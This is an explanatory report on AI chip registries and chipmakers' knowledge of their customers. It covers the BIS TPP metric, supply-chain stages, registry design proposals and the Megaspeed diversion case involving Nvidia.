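# AI chip registries and customer visibility requirements for chipmakers

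## What are AI chips, and who handles them between the factory and the user?

An AI chip registry is a record of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, listing who holds each chip and where. The registry's keeper updates the entry when a chip changes hands or moves. Customer visibility is what a chipmaker knows about its direct buyers, their customers and the final users of its chips. The two subjects are related because a chip can pass through half a dozen companies before anyone uses it, and none of them knows the whole route.

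People want registries and better visibility for three purposes. Export-control officials want to know whether chips have reached countries or companies that their governments meant to keep them from. Some policy researchers want regulators to be able to check who owns enough chips to train a very large AI model, the aim of a 2023 registry proposal in the magazine Asterisk. Intelligence agencies could use sales records to judge how much computing power other countries' AI programs have.

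### Chips, servers and racks

Training an AI model means running a great deal of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers along the way. Nearly all of that work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, over and over. An AI chip does thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. Nvidia, a Californian company, sells the most GPUs. Google's tensor processing units and the chips that some cloud companies design for themselves do the same job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" only for high-end data center parts, which excludes gaming cards and the small processors in phones.

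Nvidia's H100 is a good example of an AI chip. According to Nvidia, the main version has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts, and server makers fit it into machines that hold four or eight. A server is a complete computer with its own ordinary processors, memory and network connections. In an eight-chip H100 server, the GPUs alone can draw 5.6 kilowatts. A rack is the cabinet that holds servers. In Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, the whole rack works as one computer. *Business*, the opening chapter of Nvidia's 2026 annual filing, describes a liquid-cooled rack design that joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

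Nvidia sells its data center products as whole racks, parts of racks or modules, so a crate might hold one chip, eight or 72. Anyone counting chips has to know what is in each crate.

### Measuring a chip's power

US officials measure AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Its formula is:

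TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (the multiply-and-add step described above) that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations on its datasheets.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for users of the university's computing cluster, explains that such figures assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and that they halve without it. BIS counts only the figure without sparsity, which is 989.5 trillion operations, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates, so the score is 2 × 494.75 ×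 16 = 15,832. The H100 does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the score is the same. It does only 67 trillion operations on the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for simulations, which would give a score of 4,288. When the scores differ, BIS uses the highest.

A data center chip is in the agency's top class of controlled AI chips if its TPP is at least 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. Smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualify if their "performance density", which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, is high enough.

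TPP is a crude measure. It is based on the highest speed the manufacturer advertises and ignores how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips. But anyone can calculate it from a datasheet, and it can be summed across chips: eight H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 127,000. The product name alone is less precise. Tübingen's page also lists a plug-in card version of the H100 whose listed figures give a TPP of about 12,100, so a record that said only "H100" would leave nearly a quarter of the computing power uncertain.

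### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs the H100 but does not manufacture it. Its engineers produce a layout file, and the company orders the chips from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. At this stage Nvidia knows what the chip can do but may not yet know who will buy it.

TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for the H100 and prints its circuits onto silicon wafers. Its records show who ordered the wafers and how many it delivered. A foundry can also estimate a chip's number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. BIS describes two ways to do this: multiply the chip's area by the number of transistors that the process fits into a square millimeter, or run standard design software on the layout file. It is harder for a foundry to establish how fast the finished product will be and for whom the customer is really designing it. This hardly matters when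 the customer is Nvidia, but it can when the customer is an obscure design firm. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that foundries had serious trouble spotting customers who misstated a chip's performance.

A packaging firm then mounts the bare piece of silicon, called the die, next to stacks of fast memory, seals them into one part and tests it. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) names Amkor and SPIL as packagers for its growing US production line, with TSMC making the chips in Arizona. A packager records dies received, parts finished and parts scrapped, and these records are about the closest thing anyone has to a register of every AI chip made. According to the Asterisk essay, manufacturers also already tag each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. The packager knows where the designer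 wants the parts sent, but learns little else about who will eventually own them.

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual accounts, separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations), cloud companies and AI developers. Nvidia has orders, invoices and delivery addresses for its direct customers, but it relies partly on estimates for the customers beyond them. For example, it estimated that 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan, home of several large server makers, was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

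A chipmaker's sales records can also mislead outsiders about who uses its chips and where. Three direct customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), a news report on the accounts. Those three are not necessarily the biggest users of its chips, since several operators may buy through one server maker. The location of a buyer's head office also does not show where the machines are.

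The server maker builds the chips into servers or racks. Foxconn and Wistron do this for Nvidia in Texas. A careful server maker can match each chip's serial number to that of the machine containing it. Later tracing would depend most on this record, because from here on the paperwork lists servers, not chips. The agency also classifies the two differently for export, with a bare H100 under 3A090.a and a typical server under 5A992.z. If the server maker is building to order for a large cloud company, it also knows where the machine is going. If it sells to a dealer, it may not know where the machine goes after the dealer's warehouse.

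Distributors and integrators buy servers and resell them, sometimes to one another. Each has an invoice for the purchase and another for the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that a seller ask whether its customer will use the goods, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out their computing power. If the customer plans to keep them in stock, there may be no next buyer to name yet. Even a truthful answer may no longer hold a year later. According to CSIS, exporters generally cannot see whether their customer passes the chips on again.

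The data center operator is the last stop on the physical route. It installs the servers, powers them and connects them to a network, and it knows better than anyone where a chip is, down to its position in the rack. Some operators use the chips themselves. Others rent them out, including giants such as Microsoft and Amazon and newer "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. The giants still buy the most from Nvidia, $60.1 billion of data center products in that October quarter. But the other group, which includes neoclouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, bought $47.5 billion, up from $16.1 billion a year earlier. Its share of the total rose from about 31 to 44 percent, so more of the chips are going to owners that are less well known in the industry.

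A cloud tenant uses AI chips over the network and never handles them. It opens an account and either pays by the hour or signs a contract for months or years. The operator gets a name, a billing address and a log of how much computing the tenant used. It does not automatically learn what the tenant computed or whether the tenant was working for somebody else. Companies earlier in the supply chain usually learn nothing about the tenant.

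Not every chip goes through all these steps. When a large cloud company buys directly from Nvidia, Nvidia knows who operates the chips but not which customers rent them. When chips pass through several dealers, the designer knows less about who has them and who uses them.

### The language of export control

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a stated destination and user. An application to export AI chips must include a purchase order and the total TPP of the goods. If the Bureau of Industry and Security approves the application, it generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered. The government therefore has a record of the buyer, destination, number of chips, and computing power for each licensed export. This record describes the deal as of the day it was approved. A sale within the United States produces no such record because it is not an export.

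The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the roles of the parties named in the file. Suppose a cloud company in Chile buys fifty servers, and a freight agent in Panama transfers them from one ship to another. The Chilean company is the purchaser, the "ultimate consignee" (the party abroad that receives the goods) and the end user (the party that receives and finally uses them). The freight agent is an "intermediate consignee" and cannot be the end user. These definitions date from 2000, with an amendment in 2008, and they fit machine tools better than rented chips, where one company receives the hardware and another does the computing. The operator is normally the end user in the export papers, and its tenants may not appear in them.

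The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a buyer's chain of ownership. The Chilean firm might belong to a holding company in a third country, which belongs to a group in Beijing. A delivery address would not reveal this ownership, which matters because US controls cover companies if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries.

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its license or sale terms did not allow. It can happen within one country. If the Chilean firm sells twenty of its fifty servers to another company in Chile that the license did not cover, it has diverted them. BIS calls such a change of user or use inside one country a "transfer (in-country)" and can require a license for it.

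Remote access, by contrast, doesn't require moving any chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, explains it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity. A foreign developer can train a model this way on chips that it could never lawfully import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to the same chips using "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI", following a presidential order.

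### A record and a seller's knowledge

The Asterisk essay, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes nearly the simplest possible registry. Its keeper would record the owner of each chip under the unique number the chip already carries, update the record at every sale, and note which chips have broken or gone out of service. The author thought a government agency would most likely run it. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry among the policies they examine, though they disagree about which of those policies would be desirable. They argue that chips are better suited to this oversight than data or software because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and that only a few companies make.

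Customer visibility has no such fixed form. It sits in contracts, emails, site visits and the memories of sales staff, and much of it comes from know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the steps a seller takes to establish who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. The BIS guidance on diversion gives a fair idea of what good visibility would include: the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, the address where the machines will stand, the name of the end user if the customer is not the one, and, for a cloud company, whether it will train models for Chinese clients. (Sastry and colleagues also use the word "visibility", for a government's ability to follow AI development in general, which is a wider idea.)

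A chip registry can exist without customer visibility, and vice versa. Nvidia might know which building a cloud customer uses and who its major tenants are, while nobody keeps a list of the chips in that building. Or a registry might hold the correct owner and address for every chip in a warehouse, while the seller doesn't know that the owner is a shell company with a parent in Beijing. In practice, a registry's accuracy depends on how well sellers know their customers. If a server maker believes a dealer's false story about the buyer, the registry will list a false name beside a genuine serial number.

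## What would a chip registry record?

### How the idea developed

Shavit (2023) proposed one of the earliest designs for a chip registry in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The registry was part of a scheme to let governments that distrust each other check compliance with a treaty on training large AI models. Each chip would store traces of its work, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Sampling only works if the inspectors know about every chip, so the scheme includes a "chip owner directory" that lists each finished chip's unique number and its owner's name. To compile it, monitors would count the output of the world's advanced chip factories, of which there were then fewer than two dozen, and follow the silicon through cutting and packaging. If parts went missing on the way, the company that last held them would have to account for them.

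Later that year the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied the idea to export control. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes a pilot registry of exported chips, because BIS had no reliable way of knowing where those chips ought to be. BIS would attach a reporting duty to export licenses that it would normally approve, and owners would report any chips they resold, destroyed or lost. CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million, most of it for setting up the registry.

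Sastry and colleagues described an international registry in 2024, in which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. Before that year's US election, the research group Convergence Analysis looked at how an American registry would work in law in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*. The group expected the registry to require registration at manufacture and reports of later transfers. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, so the government would need only two or three companies to comply. Reports of sales between two foreign companies looked much harder to require, because the government had no precedent for demanding them. Convergence Analysis thought the government would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

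*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS paper, argues instead that BIS could adopt the paper's draft text for the export regulations with its existing powers and budget. CNAS seems right about the law for American chips, because BIS can already require a license when one foreign company passes a controlled chip to another, and a report is less of a burden than a license. But Convergence Analysis also predicted that allied governments would object to American surveillance of their companies, and the CNAS draft does nothing to prevent those objections.

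The more detailed designs of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly because they target different adversaries. CNAS is concerned with dealers and shell companies, so its draft covers only changes that involve a foreign place or company. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry about governments that sign a treaty and then cheat. Because a government might make its own unlisted chips, they would also register chip factories, data centers and some chipmaking machines. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, and would add each buyer's declared end use and checks by customs officers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares a record that runs from fabrication to destruction with the accounts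 that governments keep of nuclear material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go beyond registration by requiring owners to house their chips in monitored buildings, though they would still own them.

Proposals also differ on whether to register chips or the places that hold them. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, asked BIS to register any large collection of advanced chips inside the United States. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would register both chips and data centers but put more trust in tracking chips. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so a register of large sites could miss a group of small ones. A chip register handles this better. *Does Distributed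 Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that training across scattered sites is less efficient and so takes more chips in total, which are hard to gather if most chips are registered.

### What an entry would contain

A useful entry has about seven fields: a unique identifier, the model and its TPP, the seller, the owner, the end user, the site and the chip's status.

The identifier is the easiest item to record because chipmakers already number their chips. CNAS's draft specifies the most tamper-resistant identifier that someone can inspect on the device, so a paper label would not qualify if the chip also carries an electronic number.

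TPP belongs in the entry because officials need to add it up. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 758 H100s) to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten. A registry that stored TPP could immediately show which sites have enough chips to exceed the limit.

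A registry would need separate fields for the seller, owner and end user because they are often three different companies. Exporters already collect much of this information. A January 2026 licensing rule requires applicants to identify their customers' end users in eight named jurisdictions, including China and Russia, with legal names, addresses, ownership and any intermediaries (Mayer Brown, 2026).

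CNAS's draft has fewer fields. For each item, the report would list the serial number, product name, export classification, whether the item is lost, the contact details of the new owner and of whoever owns or operates the site, and the dates of the transfer. The draft has no field for the end user or the ultimate parent, and its definition of an ownership change excludes leases. If a Malaysian company bought 500 servers and leased them all to a Chinese-owned tenant without moving them, the owner and address would stay the same and nobody would have to report the lease.

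This gap matters more now than it did in 2025. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November rule, a change in who uses the computing power can require new authorization even when the chips are already installed. To help enforce that rule, a registry would need to record large tenants. This would probably be the hardest field to keep up to date, because tenants change far more often than owners do and only the data center operator can name them.

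### When an entry would change, and who would report it

The proposals differ on who must report. CNAS's draft requires the owner to report a transfer before it happens, while Scher and Thiergart would have owners and data center operators register their own chips. The table lists the companies that learn of each event first.

| Event | Who could report it | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|
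| Manufacture | Packager or chip designer | Opens the entry with identifier, model and TPP |
| Assembly | Server maker | Links the chip's number to the server's number |
| Sale | Old owner, with the new owner confirming | Seller, owner, end user |
| Transfer within a group, or a merger | Old owner, or the company taking control | Owner, ultimate parent |
| Relocation | Owner or data center operator | Site |
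| Repair | Operator and repair shop | Status, plus an entry for the replacement |
| Loss | Owner | Status |
| Scrapping | Owner, with the recycler confirming | Closes the entry |

It makes sense to have the seller report a sale because a dealer that wants more Nvidia chips has something to lose. CNAS notes that BIS could fine the dealer or put it on the Entity List, a list of companies that face special export restrictions. But if only the seller reports, a fictitious buyer never has to do anything. If the buyer also had to confirm the sale, the registry's keeper could compare the two statements.

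Under CNAS's draft, a seller must report a transfer by the last day of the following month, so a sale on 1 July could go unrecorded until 31 August. The chips could change hands again in those 61 days.

A registry could become unreliable within a few years if it didn't record chips replaced during repairs. CNAS's 2023 paper estimated that about 5 percent of A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, fail each year in heavy use. This is an informed guess, based on Nvidia's specification and on how much more often an older GPU had failed in a supercomputer than its maker's figures implied. At that rate, about one serial number in seven would be wrong after three years if replacements went unrecorded.

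Loss and scrapping are the easiest events to lie about because there is no chip left to inspect. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. CNAS's 2025 draft is weaker on this point than its 2023 proposal. The 2025 draft's reports have a box for lost items, but only a change of location or ownership triggers a report, so an owner that destroyed chips on its own premises would not have to report it. The Chip Security Act, in the draft published by the House Rules Committee, would require license holders to report chips that turn up in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The bill is heading into the annual defense act, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

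### Three designs and the questions they answer

Registries can differ in how much they record. The simplest design is a periodic sales total, such as a quarterly report of how many chips of each model the chipmaker sold and to which countries. A shipment record is more detailed, with one entry for each delivery to each customer. An ownership record has an entry for every chip and follows it from owner to owner.

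| Question | Sales totals | Shipment record | Ownership record |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power did a country's buyers order this quarter? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which company took delivery of these 500 servers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who holds the chip with this serial number? | No | First customer only, if the seller listed the numbers | Last declared owner |
| How many chips should be in this building today? | No | Only if nothing has moved since delivery | Yes |
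| Who is renting the chips? | No | Only if the customer names its tenants | Only if the operator names its tenants |

Sales totals are easy to report because one line can cover 50,000 chips. They would show a sudden jump in sales to a small country but not who was behind it. Their accuracy also depends on how well the chipmaker knows where its buyers are, which Nvidia partly estimates. BIS already requires periodic reporting in one part of its rules. Katten notes that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the recipient must report monthly.

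The main advantage of a shipment record is that the seller can keep it without anyone else's help. An official could use it to spot a new company ordering far more chips than it could plausibly power, or several buyers that share a delivery address. But it doesn't track the chips after delivery, so if a customer sells ten of its eighty servers a week later, the record will still list all eighty.

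An ownership record needs every later owner to cooperate, including small dealers in countries where BIS has little reach. It would also need frequent updates. CNAS estimated in 2023 that there were about a million controlled chips outside the United States, and a 5 percent annual failure rate would mean 50,000 replacements a year, each closing one entry and opening another. CNAS's 2025 draft is a compromise between the two designs. Companies would file one report per transfer, as in a shipment record, but would list every serial number, so BIS could reconstruct the ownership history of any item whose owners had all reported.

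### Which chips to include

Every registry needs a minimum chip performance and a minimum quantity. BIS's top class of AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, but Aarne and Petrie would set the registration threshold comparatively low. A database entry costs little, and a regulator that later decides a weaker chip is dangerous will want to know where it is. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal for a chip register, similarly argues that dropping chips from the register later is easy, but tracing them to add them is much harder. It also warns that chipmakers design around definitions, as Nvidia did when it made the H800 and H20 to fit under US export limits.

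It is harder to decide whether a registry should include gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data center chips, but they would probably exempt them because they think a large company or government could not build a big cluster of gaming cards without somebody noticing. That argument is reasonable for a treaty on giant training runs but less convincing for export control. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs on exposed monitoring pages with Chinese internet addresses, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). They included 374 chips of the newer Blackwell generation and 1,156 RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have been under US export restrictions since 2023. Lava said that an internet address is weak evidence of location. A registry that exempted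 gaming cards would not record the RTX 4090s, the larger of those two groups.

CNAS's 2023 paper suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as they stayed a small part of the market. Its 2025 draft requires reports only for more than 100 items in any three-month period. The same paper estimates that the average seller in China sells about 200 controlled GPUs a year, or 50 a quarter, which is half the threshold. An honest dealer who supplied several such sellers could still exceed 100 in total, but the draft does not specify whether to add up transfers by seller or by buyer.

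The definition of an item also matters. The draft covers goods classified under 4A090, a category for computers that contain AI chips. Read literally, it leaves out bare chips, which come under 3A090, and the many servers that BIS puts under 5A992.z. The November rule covers all three categories. And if a 72-chip rack counts as one item, a company could sell 100 racks containing 7,200 chips without reporting them. A threshold in TPP would avoid this counting problem, since the total is the same however the manufacturer groups the chips into products.

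### Chips inside servers

A registry could record racks, since registering a rack is easier than opening it and reading the numbers on 72 liquid-cooled chips. Berlinski recounts in *The Serial Number* how Bloomberg found that a Shanghai company had put up a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as collateral for a $14 million loan and had written the rack's serial number on the application. Such racks cannot legally go to China without a license. If a registry had included rack numbers, investigators could have looked up the last declared owner the same day.

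But a rack keeps its number when someone takes chips out of it, so the registry also needs the server maker's record of which chips went into which machine. Software can then do most of the checking. Nvidia's monitoring tool, which was behind Lava's discovery, reports the model and unique identifier of every GPU it detects. About 86 percent of the Blackwell chips showed up in groups of eight, as they would in ordinary servers. An operator could send the registry the same kind of list every month without opening any cabinets, but the operator controls the software and could edit the list before sending it.

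### Chips already sold

A new registry would have no record of the millions of chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any registries that governments already have. The registry's operator would start with the serial numbers that each chipmaker has shipped and ask the first buyers to confirm that they still have the chips or to name whoever bought them. It would then ask the later buyers the same question.

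Aarne and Petrie expect a registry to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most AI chips in a limited number of large data centers. Nvidia could help with some of the rest. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets operators verify the identity and location of their chips, covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026). Nvidia can't necessarily locate all of them, because it doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that runs the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

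A census would probably miss smuggled chips more often than others, because cloud companies with nothing to hide will answer it, while a shell company that shipped its servers to Shenzhen in 2024 has probably closed. CNAS's median estimate is that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China that year. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many older chips, but expected them to matter less as new ones improved. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treats older chips as a greater concern because developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware in one training run. Someone could add old unregistered chips to a registered cluster and exceed a legal limit on computing power without the regulator knowing.

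Even so, a partial census is useful. The keeper can take the list of shipped chips and remove those that owners have confirmed or scrapped, leaving the serial numbers that nobody has accounted for. If one of those chips turns up later, investigators at least know which customer first received it.

### One rack, six entries

In this invented example, a chip designer orders 72 chips, numbered 1 to 72, each with a TPP of 40,000. A server maker in Texas installs them in one rack, four to each of its 18 trays, and sells the rack to a cloud company in Portugal.

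| Date | Event | Reported by | What the registry records | Chips in the rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2027 | Manufacture | Packager | Chips 1–72, owned by the designer, in stock | – |
| 2 June 2027 | Sale and assembly | Designer and server maker | Server maker owns chips 1–72, now in rack R1 in Texas | 72 |
| 20 July 2027 | Sale | Server maker, cloud company confirms | Cloud company is owner and end user, site is Lisbon | 72 |
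| 10 October 2027 | Repair | Cloud company and server maker | Chips 5 and 50 go back to Texas, chips 73 and 74 replace them | 72 |
| 15 January 2028 | Relocation | Cloud company | Site changes to Porto | 72 |
| 3 March 2028 | Scrapping | Cloud company, recycler confirms | A coolant leak ruins a tray, entries for chips 33–36 close | 68 |

On 1 September 2028 somebody counts the chips in the rack and finds 60. To work out how many there should be, the keeper takes the cloud company's stock on the day of delivery, adds what it has received since then and subtracts what it has disposed of:

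72 (opening stock) + 2 (replacements) − 6 (two returned, four scrapped) = 68

The count is eight short. The missing chips have a combined TPP of 320,000, as much as about 20 H100s. The keeper can also compare the numbers read from the rack with those on the list to see that chips 65 to 72 are missing. That is two whole trays, which looks more like removal than scattered failures.

The simpler designs would do much worse. The designer's sales totals would show 74 chips sold to a server maker in Texas and nothing about Portugal. A shipment record would show that the cloud company had received 74 chips, so a count of 60 would leave 14 unaccounted for. The record would not include the innocent explanation for six of them.

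Eight missing chips do not prove diversion, because the trays might be at the server maker for repair, with the paperwork late. The keeper can check this by drawing up the same balance for the server maker. If the trays are there, it should have eight more chips than its entries account for. If no registered company has a surplus, the chips have gone to someone outside the registry, or someone is hiding them.

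A high reporting threshold would weaken this reasoning. Under CNAS's draft, a company that transferred only eight chips in three months would not have to report the transfer, so a shortfall of eight could be a sale that nobody had to record. The balance also depends on who counts the chips. If the cloud company counts its own and writes down 68, the records balance, and chips 65 to 72 remain listed as working normally in Porto.

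## How much do chipmakers know about where their chips end up?

Nvidia has tried to count chips at a customer's site, but the customer, Megaspeed, got in the way. Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud that had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that servers often sat in boxes at data centers for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

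Most of the public evidence on what chipmakers know concerns Nvidia, and much of it concerns Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that smugglers have taken servers with its chips into China. Megaspeed has not been shown to have sent any of them. US prosecutors are investigating the company but have announced no charges, and it denies wrongdoing.

### The Megaspeed case, date by date

- 2023: Megaspeed emerged as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Its founder was Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang, who has acknowledged an affair with her). Nvidia gave the company its stamp of approval within four days of its creation, Bloomberg found in a report that the Straits Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site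 tied to Alice Huang*.
- 2024: The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. This date and those for May and June 2025 come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarized in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.
- September 2024: An official from BIS visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia, where US officials were concerned to find Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia, according to a New York Times investigation retold in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.
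- May 2025: Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list. BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang.
- Late summer 2025: Teter phoned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, to ask about the case.
- October 2025 to February 2026: More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to shipping records that The New York Times examined and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* describes.
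- 23 November 2026: Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, as reported in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and that it was still investigating.

Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware up to November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure given in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Reuters found 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 totaling $13.3 billion, but these don't show that the hardware was delivered, and some covered customer deposits and loans. One approval was for a $1.52 billion order of 440 Blackwell systems. The price of about $3.5 million each suggests they were whole racks. The customer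 was Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

The Apex order is less incriminating than it looks because the agreement behind it was for computing power. Apex would use chips in data centers outside China, which US rules largely allowed until November 2026. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* notes that the documents do not name the end users or show any hardware reaching China. Washington blacklisted Apex as well, but Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

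Unopened servers at a data center could mean that someone plans to ship them on after the inspection, or only that the power supply or cooling is not ready. An inspector cannot tell which from one visit. A second visit would help if the inspector had a list of serial numbers from the first, because the same machines should still be there, in boxes or in racks.

### Why the warnings did not stop the shipments

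Commerce was suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia heard about those suspicions after the September visit at the latest. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Nvidia did not stop selling to Megaspeed until June 2025, and the government did not publicly restrict the company until November 2026.

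Nvidia says that it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but its no-sale list was internal, and it disclosed the block only in November 2026. The Entity List is public and applies to anyone handling American-controlled goods, including a server maker in Taiwan. During the 17 months between the two listings, a server maker outside Nvidia's control could still lawfully sell to Megaspeed if it knew of no reason to refuse. That may explain the $800 million of later deliveries, but Nvidia has not said whether it does. It gave no explanation when The New York Times showed it some of the shipping records in November 2026.

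Bloomberg independently found a similar amount. In Malaysian trade records for November 2025, it counted at least 17,544 GB300 chips going to Megaspeed, with a total value of roughly $787 million, as Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relates. The two sums probably cover many of the same shipments, so adding them together would be a mistake.

Several parties held records that could have exposed these deliveries. The server makers had invoices, Malaysian customs had import declarations, and commercial firms sell compiled trade data. Nvidia knew it had blocked Megaspeed. An analyst who searched the import data for the companies on Nvidia's blocked list would have found the shipments within weeks. Apparently, nobody with the list did that search, or nobody acted on the result.

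When Nvidia disclosed its Megaspeed sales to the US government, it understated them by about 50,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Commerce had asked about indirect as well as direct sales, so Nvidia may have undercounted innocently because it did not know which of the chips it sold to server makers went on to Megaspeed. If so, it could not work out what its largest customer in the region had bought, even when federal investigators asked.

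The investigation slowed down after Teter's phone call. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* carries Bloomberg's account, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that BIS staff then had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval. The same people said that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work in late 2025, and that BIS already had enough evidence to move forward. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement. Nvidia says its outreach was meant to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. A better registry would not have removed this delay, because BIS already had grounds for suspicion and its leaders decided what staff could do with them.

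Megaspeed says that it runs a lawful business, complies with US export controls and parted with Alice Huang in August 2025.

### What Nvidia's managers knew

For years Nvidia denied that its chips were being diverted. In a Bloomberg interview in November 2025, Jensen Huang said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. But on 1 December 2026 he told House members behind closed doors that chips had been diverted, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. Two days later he publicly told senators that the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

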